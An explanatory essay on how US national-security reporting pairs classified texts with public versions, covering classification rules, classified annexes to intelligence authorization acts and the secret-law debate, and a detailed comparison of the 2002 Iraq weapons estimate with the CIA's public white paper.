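# Classified annexes and public summaries in national-security reporting, and whether they would suit frontier AI safety reports

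## How a report comes to have a secret part and a public part

Governments often have to report on things they also want to keep secret, such as a rival's weapons programme or the progress of a war. A common solution is to write two texts, one for readers with a security clearance and one for everyone else. In the United States the secret text is often a classified annex, a separate part of a report whose main body is public. A public version is any unclassified text that an agency issues in place of a classified one or alongside it, such as a summary or a copy with passages blacked out. Most people see only the public version and have to trust that it matches the secret one. Since June 2026 US agencies have tested AI models under classification, so the same problem now arises for reports on the dangers of AI.

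### What makes information classified

American secrecy rules come almost entirely from presidents' executive orders. The main exception, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, is nuclear weapons information, which has its own statute, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. President Barack Obama set the current general rules in *Executive Order 13526* (2009). The Freedom of the Press Foundation's *New executive order gives DOGE more control of agency records* pointed to hints that the Trump administration was considering a replacement. But Obama's order was still in force in August 2026, when the head of the Information Security Oversight Office, which oversees the system, cited it in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) as the source of the rules.

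Under the order, an official may classify information only if four conditions hold. The official must have the authority to classify. The government must own or control the information, or have produced or commissioned it. This complicates classifying a private company's own safety report. The information must fall into one of eight categories, including military plans, intelligence sources and methods, foreign relations, weapons of mass destruction, and scientific or technological matters related to national security. Finally, the official must judge that a leak could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and must be able to describe the damage. If there is significant doubt, the official is supposed to leave the information unclassified.

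The three levels differ only in how bad the expected damage is. "Confidential" means damage, "Secret" means serious damage and "Top Secret" means exceptionally grave damage. The President, the Vice President, agency heads and officials the President designates can classify information, and they can delegate that power in writing to named subordinates or posts. If an official can't name an earlier date for the secrecy to end, the information stays classified for ten years by default. The official can extend this to 25 years for more sensitive material. A few things, such as the identities of human sources, can be protected for longer.

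Most classification is derivative, meaning that it carries over from material that is already secret. Anyone who extracts or summarises such material must copy its markings into the new document, and needs no special authority to do so. The Knight First Amendment Institute reports 58,501 original classification decisions in 2017 and 49 million derivative ones, or more than 800 to one. There has been no government-wide count since, because the agencies' data were so poor. So the person who drafts a report is usually working with secrets that someone else classified, and cannot release them just because they seem harmless.

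Executive Order 13526 also forbids officials to classify information, or keep it classified, in order to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, or to save a person or agency from embarrassment. This rule is hard for outsiders to enforce. People who already have access to a document can challenge its markings, and the order promises them protection against retribution. Members of the public can ask an agency to review a document they can identify, and can then appeal to an interagency panel. According to the Information Security Oversight Office, that panel had more than 1,200 appeals waiting in August 2026, more than half of them because an agency had missed a deadline.

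### Four ways of pairing the texts

There are four basic arrangements:

- A public report with a classified annex. The intelligence agencies' yearly report to Congress on worldwide threats may take this form.
- A secret report with a public summary. In 2007 Congress told the CIA's director to publish a version of the executive summary of an internal report on the agency's accountability over the attacks of September 11, 2001.
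- Two parallel versions. Agencies must periodically review their guides to what is secret, report the results to the oversight office, and release an unclassified version of that report.
- One text with redactions. Congress's joint inquiry into the September 11 attacks had 28 pages that stayed secret when the rest came out; the intelligence committees eventually released them with some passages removed.

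*The Protection of Classified Information* (Congressional Research Service, 2023) is the source for the CIA summary example and also covers the 28 pages. The parallel versions example comes from the executive order itself. A report can combine these forms. The public part of the Senate intelligence committee's study of CIA detention and interrogation was an executive summary, and the committee negotiated redactions to it with the Obama administration.

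These arrangements differ in how much an outsider can tell about what is missing. Redactions normally leave a mark, so a reader can see where the gaps are and roughly how long they are. A reader may know that an annex exists without knowing its size or subject. A summary or parallel version may leave no trace of what was removed or changed. If the secret text has "probably" where the public text has "will", the public reader can't see that the wording differs.

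Officials can't choose freely among the four. When secrets make up only a small part of a document, Executive Order 13526 requires them to put those secrets in a classified addendum "whenever practicable", or else to write a product that can circulate at the lowest possible level of secrecy. Congress often specifies the format when it orders a report. OpenJurist's *50 USC 404d*, which reproduces a former section of the US Code, contains the stock wording that the report "shall be submitted in unclassified form, but may include a classified annex". That clause doesn't itself limit what goes in the annex, so anything properly classified can go there, including the main finding.

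Congress can be stricter about what goes in an annex. *Annual reports on worldwide threats*, the section of the U.S. Code that governs the yearly threat report, allows an annex "only for the protection of intelligence sources and methods", and the full sentence, which FindLaw reproduces, specifies that these must relate to the matters in the report. On a plain reading, a judgment can't be moved to the annex just because it is diplomatically awkward, even though foreign relations is one of the eight categories that can justify classification. It is less clear how much this achieves in practice, because almost any intelligence judgment rests on some source, and the clause doesn't appoint anyone to check whether a passage had to be in the annex.

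(Annexes to the acts that authorise intelligence and defence spending are a special case, because they can carry legal force.)

### Who reads the secret part, and who clears the public one

According to the Congressional Research Service, a person generally needs three things to read a classified annex: an agency's finding that they are eligible (a security clearance), a signed nondisclosure agreement, and a "need to know" the particular information for an authorised government task. Executive branch officials decide who has that need, and agencies can waive this requirement for historical researchers and some former officials. When a report goes to Congress, the statute usually names the committees that receive it. The threat report goes to the intelligence and armed services committees of both chambers.

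These legislators and the inspectors, auditors and any outside reviewers who can read both texts are the cleared overseers. Everyone else depends on them, but they may know that a public version is misleading and have no right to explain why.

The drafter of a public version starts from the markings in the classified document. The originating agency has to mark which portions are secret and at what level, so in principle the drafter can build the public text from the unclassified portions. In practice, facts that are each unclassified can become secret when combined, if the combination reveals something new. The most interesting portions are also often secret, so someone has to declassify or reword them.

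The power to declassify belongs first to the agency that classified the material. The Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest* (2025) describes the other routes. The Director of National Intelligence, who coordinates the intelligence agencies, can release intelligence after consulting the head of the originating agency. The President can declassify anything that originated in the executive branch. Congress can order a declassification review by statute. The House and Senate intelligence committees can also vote to disclose secrets they hold. The President then has five days to object in writing, and the question can go to the full chamber.

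Congress has barely used that last route, though it looks like a serious check on the executive. The Congressional Research Service found one instance in the House up to early 2023. In 2018 the House committee voted to release a memorandum by its Republican chairman, Devin Nunes, about surveillance during the 2016 election campaign. President Trump agreed to declassify it, so the full House did not need to vote. The committee then voted to release the Democratic minority's memorandum too, but Trump declined to declassify it unless the committee accepted the Justice Department's proposed redactions.

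A public record can be lopsided because of what officials release as well as what they withhold. This worry came up again in July 2026. According to Defense One's *Trump says Pulte can declassify 'whatever' he wants* (2026), Trump publicly gave Bill Pulte, the acting Director of National Intelligence, permission to declassify whatever he wanted, and a former official warned that Pulte might skip the usual consultation with the agency that produced the records. The White House was also collecting documents, mostly about the 2020 election, and planned to declassify some in ways that could support Trump's claims of fraud. The dispute concerned old records more than new reports, but the same power to declassify determines what can go into the public version of any report.

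### Uncertainty and dissent

Intelligence reports are mostly judgments about things nobody can observe directly, and a public version can include a judgment but omit the doubts about it. The agencies have common rules for expressing those doubts in all their analytic products. The rules are set out in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI).

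The directive keeps two ideas apart. Likelihood is how probable an event is. Confidence is how well the evidence and reasoning support the judgment, and it commonly comes in three levels: low, moderate and high. For likelihood, analysts must use one of two fixed sets of words, each tied to a range of percentages:

| Probability | First set of terms | Second set of terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
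| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

A paper written in 2019 by staff at the National Intelligence University (2024) gives this invented example: "Sylvania probably will invade Freedonia tomorrow. We have moderate confidence in this judgment". "Probably" puts the chance of invasion at 55 to 80 percent. "Moderate confidence" describes the basis for that estimate, which might be a couple of decent sources and some assumptions about the Sylvanian army. If the best source turned out to be unreliable, the analysts might still think an invasion probable but lower their confidence. The directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence,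 so the example uses two.

The two scales aren't fully independent. The same paper gives a second example, in which analysts judge with low confidence that Sylvania will "almost certainly" invade, and calls it nonsensical. It is hard to see how anyone could reach a probability of 95 percent from evidence they don't trust.

Confidence levels are also less standard than they look. The university's researchers found that agencies agreed on the three levels but not on how to choose between them. All gave most weight to the quality of the sources, while some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the chance of deception. "Moderate" seemed to be the default for most products. So two agencies that both report moderate confidence may not mean quite the same thing, and the explanation that follows the label can be more useful than the label itself.

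The explanation for a confidence level is the part most likely to be secret. Under the directive, analysts should describe the quality and credibility of their sources, and protecting sources is one of the main reasons for classifying anything. A public version can keep every "probably" and every confidence level with little risk to security, but it often can't explain in any detail why confidence is moderate rather than high.

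Dissent should be easier to keep. The directive requires that significant differences between agencies be brought to the attention of "customers", the officials who use the intelligence. For National Intelligence Estimates, the agencies' most authoritative joint judgments, the U.S. Code requires the National Intelligence Council, which produces them, to include the agencies' alternative views. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates*, the council circulates terms of reference, one or more analysts write a draft, and senior officials from all the agencies work through it, sometimes at great length, before the agency heads consider the result. An agency that still disagrees can have its view recorded in the text or in a "footnote". These rules protect dissent in the estimate itself, but they help much less if officials later publish only a summary.

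### Four tests for a pair of texts

Any secret text and its public version can be put to the same four tests.

1. Are the conclusions the same? A public version may leave out supporting detail and still pass. It fails if it drops or softens a main judgment, or makes a claim that the secret text does not support.
2. Is the uncertainty kept? This covers likelihood and confidence separately, and also the reasons for doubt, as far as officials can give them without exposing a source.
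3. Is dissent shown? The best case is a public text that names the dissenting agency and gives its reasons. A line to the effect that some analysts disagree is worth something, though it doesn't let a reader judge how serious the disagreement was.
4. Can someone independent compare the two texts? That person needs access to both, and must not answer to the office that wrote the public version. It also matters whether they can tell the public what they found. A senator who has read the annex and may not discuss it can press officials in private, but a voter learns nothing from the comparison.

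## The classified annexes to US intelligence and defence authorization acts

Agencies use most classified annexes to give Congress information, but Congress writes the annexes to the yearly intelligence and defence acts to instruct the agencies. It uses them to set how much the intelligence agencies may spend on secret programmes and to tell the agencies what it expects for the money, and part of what they contain is law.

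### How Congress authorises secret spending

Congress usually funds an agency in two steps. An authorization act permits programmes and sets their funding levels, and a separate appropriations act provides the money. The House and Senate intelligence committees draft an authorization act for the intelligence agencies each year. The latest to become law covers fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. Congress passed it in December 2025 as one division of a much larger defence bill, U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). The intelligence authorization act for fiscal year 2027 was still a bill at the start of December 2026.

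The process starts with the President's budget request. Each committee writes a bill, a public report explaining it, and a classified annex to the report. The two committees then negotiate a common text, with a public explanatory statement and a new joint annex. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Explanatory Statement on the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* calls that year's joint annex "the Agreement". This joint annex replaces the classified directions in the two earlier annexes on any programme that the funding tables cover.

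Those tables are the Schedule of Authorizations, and the public act depends on them for its amounts. In section 6101 Congress authorises money for intelligence activities but gives no figure. Section 6102 provides that the amounts "are those specified in the classified Schedule of Authorizations". The rest of the annex explains the amounts and gives directions about particular programmes. The few public sums for 2026 include $514 million for the CIA's retirement fund and about $679 million for an account belonging to the Director of National Intelligence (DNI). That account also gets a classified addition of unstated size. The two public sums come to roughly $1.2 billion, compared with the $81.9 billion the President had requested for national intelligence programmes.

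The public act doesn't summarize the secret Schedule, so it can't misstate it, and there are no public judgments, doubts or dissents to check against secret ones. The important test here is whether anyone independent reads both the act and the Schedule.

The President and the appropriations committees of both chambers receive the Schedule, and the President passes the relevant portions to the agencies. Congress has forbidden him to publish any of it except the overall budget figure, whatever is necessary to carry out the budget, and anything other laws require him to release. The President can normally declassify whatever originated in the executive branch, but Congress wrote this document and restricted its release.

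Legislators outside the intelligence committees can read the annex too. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) confirms that any senator may do so under the 1976 resolution that created the committee. *Is "Secret Law" Really Either?* (2014), by Christopher Donesa, the House committee's chief counsel until 2013, gives the fullest account of the House's procedure. The committee votes to open the Schedule and the annex to all members while the House considers the bill, and announces this on the House floor. Members have to sign a secrecy oath first, and anyone who breaks it can face the Ethics Committee. Otherwise, committee members may not share classified intelligence information even with colleagues in the House, who have to apply to the committee for it.

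The law professor Dakota Rudesill reported in *Classified Legislation* (2016) that the committees invite members to read the annexes in a secure room, but most never go. If that is still true, most members of Congress vote each year for a law without having seen its central figures.

The explanatory statement for 2026 illustrates what outsiders lose when an instruction is secret. In the previous year's act, Congress had publicly ordered the DNI and the Secretary of Defense to set up a working group on lessons from the war in Ukraine. The committees complained in the statement that the group didn't exist and that the agencies hadn't responded to repeated enquiries, and they gave the two officials 30 days to comply. Anyone can read the order and the complaint, and can ask later whether the group ever met. If the order had been in the annex, the agencies could have ignored it just as easily,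 and only cleared readers would have known.

### Which parts of an annex are law

In May 2015 the Federation of American Scientists, a research group with a newsletter on government secrecy, wrote that the annexes seemed to be "secret law in a strict sense". Among other evidence, it cited a Senate committee report from 1977, the year of the first separate intelligence authorization bill. The committee said that its classified report would have "the force of a Senate authorization bill" and that the agencies must comply fully with it.

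Robert Litt, then the general counsel of the DNI's office, disagreed in a letter that appears in *ODNI*, a follow-up article from the Federation of American Scientists. He argued that only the Schedule is law, and that it binds the agencies because the public act, which both chambers passed and the President signed, adopts its amounts. In his view, the rest of the annex is like any other committee report, which expresses the views of Congress but creates no legal duty. Agencies ordinarily follow it "as a matter of comity", meaning out of respect between branches of government.

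The newsletter accepted the correction. A congressional intelligence committee staff member also agreed with Litt on the technical point but doubted that it mattered much. The staff member said that agencies do follow the annexes and that the committees regard the text as "binding in practical terms". This is plausible, because an agency that disregards a committee's wishes must ask the same committee for its next budget.

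Litt's distinction comes from the constitutional rule that a bill becomes law only if both chambers pass it and then present it to the President. An annex doesn't go through that process, so Congress gives it legal force through a sentence in the public act, a method lawyers call incorporation by reference. How much of the annex becomes law depends on the wording of that sentence, and Congress has sometimes incorporated much more than the Schedule. Rudesill found that the defence authorization acts for 1991 to 2002, and the defence appropriations acts for 1991 to 1995, incorporated their classified annexes whole, so Litt's description would have been wrong for those acts. More recently, Congress has usually given legal force only to the budget levels in the defence annexes.

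The Senate Intelligence Committee statement for 2026 confirms that the Schedule "has the status of law" and adds that the executive branch "shall comply" with every direction in the two committees' reports. By Litt's reasoning, "shall comply" doesn't create law, because it appears in an explanatory statement and not in the act. The act gives that statement only the same standing as the explanatory statement that normally accompanies a negotiated bill, which is a guide to what Congress meant.

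### Rudesill's count

Rudesill, who had worked in all three branches of government, tried to measure how much secret law of this kind exists. The study covers the annual intelligence authorization, defence authorization and defence appropriations acts. Outsiders could not read the annexes, so Rudesill searched 36 years of public statutes and committee reports for references to them.

Over that period Congress wrote 124 provisions, in 68 public laws, that can reasonably be read as giving a classified document legal force. About half incorporated all or part of an annex. The others used means such as capping a programme's funding at the level in the annex or requiring the programme to follow conditions set there. At the height of the Iraq war, for example, Congress earmarked $4.8 billion for classified programmes that it described only in an annex. In the defence appropriations act for 2004,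 it ended Total Information Awareness, a controversial plan to search domestic data for signs of terrorism, and provided for a new counterterrorism programme that was also described in the annex. Including committee reports, Rudesill found at least 271 reports with classified addenda since 1977.

Both parties had taken part in the practice, under six presidents. Congress wrote more of these provisions between 2011 and 2015 than in the first 15 years of the practice, even though it was passing fewer laws overall.

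These counts of references don't measure how much secret law there is. One provision might refer to a single line in a table and another to a hundred pages of instructions. Rudesill noted that nothing was publicly known even about the length of the annexes, and that Congress had never published one, with or without redactions. The rise after 2011 could mean that Congress was making more secret law or drafting its references more carefully.

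Rudesill saw no obvious alternative to the annexes, which let Congress control spending on even the most sensitive programmes. Before the 1970s, Congress mostly passed vague public statutes and explained in sealed letters which secret programmes the money was for. It wanted firmer control after two congressional investigations, led by Senator Frank Church and Representative Otis Pike, exposed abuses by the intelligence agencies. Writing in Just Security, Rudesill called it an irony that Congress began making secret law to restrain the security agencies.

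The proposed reforms therefore accept some secret law and try to limit it:

- Secret law should never give the government more power than people would expect from reading the public law.
- There should be no secret crimes, and no secret duties for the public.
- Congress should announce each new piece of secret law, and officials should explain the legal basis for secret activities as fully as they can without revealing classified facts.
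- Secret law should come with dates on which it expires and on which officials declassify it. In a brief for the Scholars Strategy Network (2016), Rudesill suggested a period of about four years.
- More than one branch of government should review secret law, and Congress should have access to all of it.

In Rudesill's view, Congress already announces the annexes fairly well, because anyone can read the sentence in the public act that refers to them. Several people in more than one branch also review the text before it takes effect. The main gap is that a Schedule stays secret indefinitely, even though it authorises money for only a single fiscal year. Disclosing the Schedule for 1978, for example, seems unlikely to do any harm now.

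### Donesa's reply to the charge of secret law

Donesa wrote before Rudesill's study appeared and was answering a different complaint. In 2013 a leak revealed that the National Security Agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. The records showed who called whom and when, but not what they said. The government relied on section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, a 2001 counterterrorism law. Critics called this "secret law" because few people reading section 215 would have guessed that it allowed bulk collection.

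Donesa answered that Congress had passed section 215 in the open, with no classified annex or secret session. The collection began in October 2001 on the President's authority, and officials moved it under section 215 only in May 2006. So the argument was about how officials had interpreted a public statute and which legislators had been told. Donesa also pointed out that the Constitution lets each chamber make its own rules and keep parts of its proceedings secret. The House had used that power to delegate oversight of intelligence sources and methods to one committee. Members often vote for a bill with different ideas of what it means, and this doesn't invalidate the law.

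This is a decent argument that the programme had valid authorisation from Congress. It is a weaker answer to a voter who wanted to know what the government was doing, since reading the statute would not have helped. It also doesn't answer the charge against the annexes, because Donesa describes classified annexes, classified schedules and secret sessions as the "hallmarks" of a law that does have secret content. Donesa defends annexes on practical grounds, arguing that without them the committees could hardly turn what they learn about secret programmes into legislation. Rudesill would agree with that, but the two disagree more about how much the public needs to know about a law for it to be legitimate.

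### The drone provision

The best-documented case of an annex shaping a policy dispute concerns drones. In a 2013 speech, President Obama suggested that the CIA's drone strike programme could move to the Department of Defense. Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, wanted the CIA to keep it and put a classified amendment into a spending bill to discourage the move. Greg Miller reported this in the Washington Post in January 2014. Politico returned to the story in April 2015, prompting the Federation of American Scientists to write about secret law the following month.

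The public was widely debating at the time whether a spy agency or the military should carry out lethal strikes. Congress took a side in a document that voters couldn't read, and voters learned of it from a reporter. The contents of the classified addenda evidently get out now and then, though Rudesill's statement that the addenda "do not leak" may be true of whole documents.

The amendment's effect is harder to judge. Without the text, an outsider can't tell whether it was a binding limit on spending or a strongly worded request of the kind Litt described. The administration may also have had its own reasons for leaving the programme where it was.

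In a 2015 report on its own work, the Senate committee itself disclosed that it had used the annexes for 2014 and 2015 to order a plan for managing the intelligence workforce, a review by Congress's auditors of duplicated effort, and closer supervision of a shared computer system. These disclosures show that the annexes contain instructions as well as budget figures. But they are a poor guide to the rest of the annexes' contents, because the committee chose what to reveal and had little reason to include anything contentious.

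### The published budget totals

The public does get totals from the secret intelligence budget. The 9/11 Commission, which investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001, recommended declassifying intelligence spending, and Congress partly did so in 2007. According to the ODNI, the DNI must now publish the total that Congress appropriated for the National Intelligence Program within 30 days of the end of each fiscal year. A later law extended the disclosure requirement to the President's budget request, which the government first disclosed in February 2011.

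The National Intelligence Program covers the main national agencies and activities. The Military Intelligence Program, which supports the armed forces, has a separate budget. No statute requires the Secretary of Defense to publish that total, but the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that the department has disclosed yearly figures going back to 2007. It gives these sums, in billions of dollars:

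| Fiscal year | National programme | Military programme | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, appropriated | 76.5 | 29.8 | 106.3 |
| 2025, requested | 73.4 | 28.2 | 101.6 |
| 2026, requested | 81.9 | 33.6 | 115.5 |

Congress appropriated $73.3 billion for the national programme for 2025, very close to the request, according to ODNI's *DNI Releases Appropriated Budget Figure For 2025 National Intelligence Program* (2025). The request for 2027 was again $81.9 billion, according to ODNI's *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026).

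These totals show that the 2026 request for the national programme was $8.5 billion higher than the previous one, but not which agency wanted the extra money or what for. Both announcements state that, apart from some unclassified appropriations, the DNI will disclose nothing else about the programme's classified budget. The 2007 law is still useful because, unlike the stock annex clause, it requires officials to release a specific fact by a deadline, so they don't decide each year whether to make it public.

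Congress has lately focused more on protecting the remaining details. In the 2026 explanatory statement, the committees asked for a study of whether agencies could use only secure systems to prepare and spend the intelligence budget. The 2027 bill would require them to use such systems, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee.

### Why the old annexes stay secret

The committees could release more by voting to disclose it. If the President objects to a vote by the Senate committee, he must do so personally and certify that the threat to the national interest outweighs the public's interest in knowing. The committee can still refer the matter to the full Senate, which debates it in closed session and can overrule the President. The House has a similar procedure but has rarely used it, as it did for the 2018 surveillance memoranda.

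A committee that wants to publish something normally negotiates with the executive branch, as the Senate committee did over its CIA detention study. This avoids a confrontation but gives the agencies a large say in what Congress can tell the public about them.

The main problem with older records is that nobody is responsible for reviewing them. In 2007 the Public Interest Declassification Board, which advises the government on secrecy, described the procedures for declassifying committee records as "irregular and limited" and recommended a formal process. In 2015 the Federation of American Scientists found that Congress had done little in response. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee had made the most sustained effort, releasing twenty volumes of transcripts from its closed hearings. The latest, released in 2010, covered 1968.

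## The October 2002 Iraq weapons estimate and its public white paper

The public version of an intelligence estimate, unlike an authorization act, can misrepresent the classified text behind it. The best-known American case is the white paper on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction that the CIA published in October 2002, a week before the Senate voted to authorize war. The intelligence agencies had just finished a classified National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) on the same subject. The NIE was badly wrong about Iraq, but it recorded doubts and dissents that most Americans did not see until after the invasion.

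### How the two texts came about

Work on the white paper began before work on the estimate. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004), an assistant to John McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director, asked for the paper in an email on May 8, 2002, as a follow-up to a White House meeting. The email went to Paul Pillar, a career CIA analyst who, as national intelligence officer for the Near East and South Asia, coordinated work on that region across the agencies. One of the CIA's military analysts had an early draft by May 22, but nobody had set a deadline, and Pillar's staff worked on it intermittently over the summer.

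When senators were debating military action against Iraq in September 2002, the agencies had never written an NIE devoted to Iraq's weapons programmes. Senator Richard Durbin requested one on September 9 in a letter to George Tenet, who as Director of Central Intelligence ran the CIA and coordinated the other agencies. Three more senators sent similar requests over the next eight days. Durbin also wanted an unclassified summary so that the public could understand the issue. Tenet resisted producing the estimate, according to the Washington Post article *Report Says CIA Distorted Iraq Data* (Priest, 2004). The agencies finished it on October 1, after about three weeks, although estimates normally take months.

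By then Pillar's staff had decided that their white paper had a weak summary and needed proper key judgments, the short list of main conclusions that opens an estimate. They declassified the ones from the NIE and adapted them. Tenet published the result on October 4, and the agencies treated it as the unclassified version that Congress had requested. But its key judgments came from the new estimate, while the body was a paper that analysts had started months earlier.

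The historian John Prados later published most of a draft of the white paper from July 2002, two months before any senator asked for the NIE. Prados (2008) pointed out in *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings* that the draft has the same illustrations as the final version and much of the same argument. Every change Prados found added a charge against Iraq or sharpened one. The changes also closely followed a memorandum from the Pentagon's policy office on the kinds of intelligence that would strengthen the case for war.

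The draft proves that the white paper did not begin as a summary of the estimate. It is weaker evidence of why officials made the later changes, since analysts revising a thin draft tend to add material anyway, and changes that matched the Pentagon's wishes weren't necessarily made to satisfy them. But Pillar largely conceded the point about purpose in Frontline's *Paul Pillar*, an interview for a television documentary, where he described the paper as "clearly requested and published for policy advocacy purposes". He did not think intelligence agencies should publish papers to win public support for a war, and he regretted his part in this one.

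### What changed between the two

Most of the main conclusions appear in both texts, often almost word for word. The table compares the passages that differ most. The classified wording comes from the Senate committee and from the Parliament of Australia's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document*, which reprints the fuller text that the White House released in 2003. "BW" and "CW" stand for biological and chemical warfare.

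| Subject | Classified estimate | White paper |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | "We judge that Iraq has some lethal and incapacitating BW agents" | "Iraq has some lethal and incapacitating BW agents" |
| Chemical production | "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production" of four named agents | "Baghdad has begun renewed production of chemical warfare agents", "probably including" the same four |
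| Chemical stockpile | "Although we have little specific information", probably 100 to 500 metric tons | "Saddam probably has stocked a few hundred metric tons of CW agents" |
| Nuclear programme | State Department: the evidence does not "add up to a compelling case" | "most analysts assess Iraq is reconstituting its nuclear weapons program"; no State Department dissent |
| Aluminium tubes | Energy Department: "the tubes probably are not part of the program" | "some believe that these tubes are probably intended for conventional weapons programs" |
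| Unmanned aircraft | Air Force: the small size "strongly suggests a primary role of reconnaissance" | An aircraft that "most analysts believe probably is intended to deliver biological warfare agents"; no Air Force dissent |
| Where Iraq might use biological weapons | A list of delivery methods, with no target | The same list, "including potentially against the U.S. Homeland" |

"We judge" marks a sentence as an inference, though it doesn't tell a reader how likely something is. The Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004), an independent comparison of the two texts by Jessica Mathews and Jeff Miller, found that officials had removed "we judge" or "we assess" from five key findings. Officials left many expressions of likelihood unchanged, so both texts say that Iraq "probably will have a nuclear weapon during this decade". They also added "probably" to the judgment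 about chemical production.

The white paper was much worse on confidence, the other kind of uncertainty, because it left out the estimate's list of confidence levels. The estimate included this list even though it predated the later analytic standards. It expressed high confidence that Iraq possessed banned chemical and biological weapons, and moderate confidence that Iraq was likely to have a nuclear weapon by 2007 to 2009. It expressed low confidence in its judgments of when Saddam Hussein would use such weapons, whether he would secretly attack the American homeland, and whether he would share weapons with al-Qaeda in desperation.

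The key judgments of the white paper, the CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), also omitted an admission from the estimate: "We lack specific information on many key aspects of Iraq's WMD programs". The body of the white paper includes a similar statement, but blames Iraqi concealment and describes the information as "yet to be uncovered", which assumes that there was something to find.

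The treatment of dissent was poor too. The aluminium tubes were the main physical evidence that Iraq was restarting its nuclear programme. Most agencies thought Iraq wanted them for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium for a bomb. The Energy Department, which has the government's nuclear experts, disagreed. The State Department's intelligence bureau accepted the experts' technical view and thought the tubes were most likely for artillery rockets. The bureau also doubted that Iraq had a coherent nuclear weapons programme, whereas the Energy Department still believed one was under way.

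Readers of the white paper learned only that "some" specialists disagreed about the tubes. The word "most" was also misleading about the balance of opinion, even in the classified text. The Senate committee found that "most agencies" included two that collect intelligence but don't weigh evidence from every kind of source. The four agencies that did weigh all kinds of evidence were evenly split.

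The phrase "most analysts believe" seems to have been wrong about the unmanned aircraft. Kerr (2004), in *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, reports the committee's finding that most analysts thought the aircraft had conventional missions. The Air Force, which had the main responsibility for analysing such aircraft, had made this objection in a footnote, which the white paper's drafters left out.

The phrase about the homeland is the hardest change to defend. The estimate discussed attacks on the United States in a separate passage, with conditions attached. According to that passage, Iraq would probably attempt clandestine attacks if it feared an imminent or unavoidable threat to the regime's survival, or possibly for revenge. The white paper omitted these conditions and placed the threat beside a list of things Iraq could supposedly do already. The Senate committee concluded that this "conveyed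 a level of threat" to the homeland that was inconsistent with the estimate. Mathews and Miller found a smaller addition, a reminder that Iraq's unmanned aircraft would be especially threatening if they carried chemical or biological agents.

Senator Jay Rockefeller, the committee's vice chairman, said the changes went "all in one direction, toward a more dangerous scenario", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*. This is slightly exaggerated, since the Carnegie Endowment comparison also lists omissions that made the white paper less alarming. These include judgments that Iraq had probably developed genetically engineered biological agents and that it had added much of its chemical stockpile in the past year. Officials may have left these out to protect sources. Still, the phrase about the homeland and the omissions that hid disagreement mattered more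 to the argument over whether Iraq was an urgent threat.

### The CIA's explanation

Pillar told the Senate committee's staff that "we judge" was left out for reasons of style. When he first saw the draft in May, he did not know whether the paper would be issued in the intelligence agencies' names. If it came out as a US government paper, "we" would not refer to anyone, so he advised the analyst to avoid the first person. He also thought the heading "key judgments" made it clear that everything below it was a judgment.

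This plausibly explains how the change started, because Pillar gave the instruction months before there was an NIE to distort. It is a weaker excuse for the final text. The committee pointed to a 1998 white paper on the same subject that used "we" only once but conveyed doubt in other ways, with phrases such as "the evidence strongly suggests". An editor could have removed "we" and kept the doubt by changing "we have little specific information" to "there is little specific information".

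The explanation for the missing dissents had more to do with security. Officials at the National Intelligence Council, which produced the estimate, told the committee that they didn't reveal disagreements between agencies in unclassified documents because a foreign government might learn which cover stories were plausible. If Iraq knew that an American agency believed the tubes were for rockets, it could make the same claim even if it was building centrifuges. That worry is legitimate in general, but the white paper already disclosed that some specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons. This revealed most of the cover story, so omitting the dissents mainly concealed which agencies found it credible.

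Officials said they left out the judgments about when Saddam Hussein would use his weapons because the original request had covered only what Iraq possessed, the agencies had low confidence in these judgments, and officials didn't want Saddam to know what they thought he was thinking.

Nobody has explained the phrase about the homeland. A committee aide told the Los Angeles Times that when staff asked who had inserted it, Tenet and Stuart Cohen, who oversaw the estimate, "did not know and could not explain."

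The Senate committee found no evidence that administration officials had pressured analysts to change their judgments, and a later presidential commission agreed. In the Frontline interview, Pillar objected that both inquiries had basically asked analysts whether anyone had pressured them. In his view, political influence usually works through small choices, such as a slightly stronger word or a missing caveat, made by people who know what their leaders want to hear. This is hard to prove or disprove, but many of the differences between the two texts are small changes of this kind.

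Prados found that the British government's dossier on Iraqi weapons, published on September 24, 2002, was also more alarming than a June 20 draft. An official review under Lord Butler later concluded that the dossier's language may have suggested "fuller and firmer intelligence" than there was, in a passage quoted by the Carnegie Endowment. Time reported that the review also found Iraq did not have significant, "if any", chemical or biological weapons.

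### The classified estimate was wrong too

The white paper made a bad estimate worse. The presidential WMD Commission's *Case Study* describes the underlying failure. American inspectors who searched Iraq after the invasion found no biological weapons stockpiles and no substantial chemical ones. They found no evidence that Iraq had tried to rebuild its nuclear weapons capability after 1991, and concluded that the tubes were best explained by its efforts to make 81-millimetre rockets. About the only thing the agencies got right was that Iraq had missiles with a longer range than the United Nations allowed.

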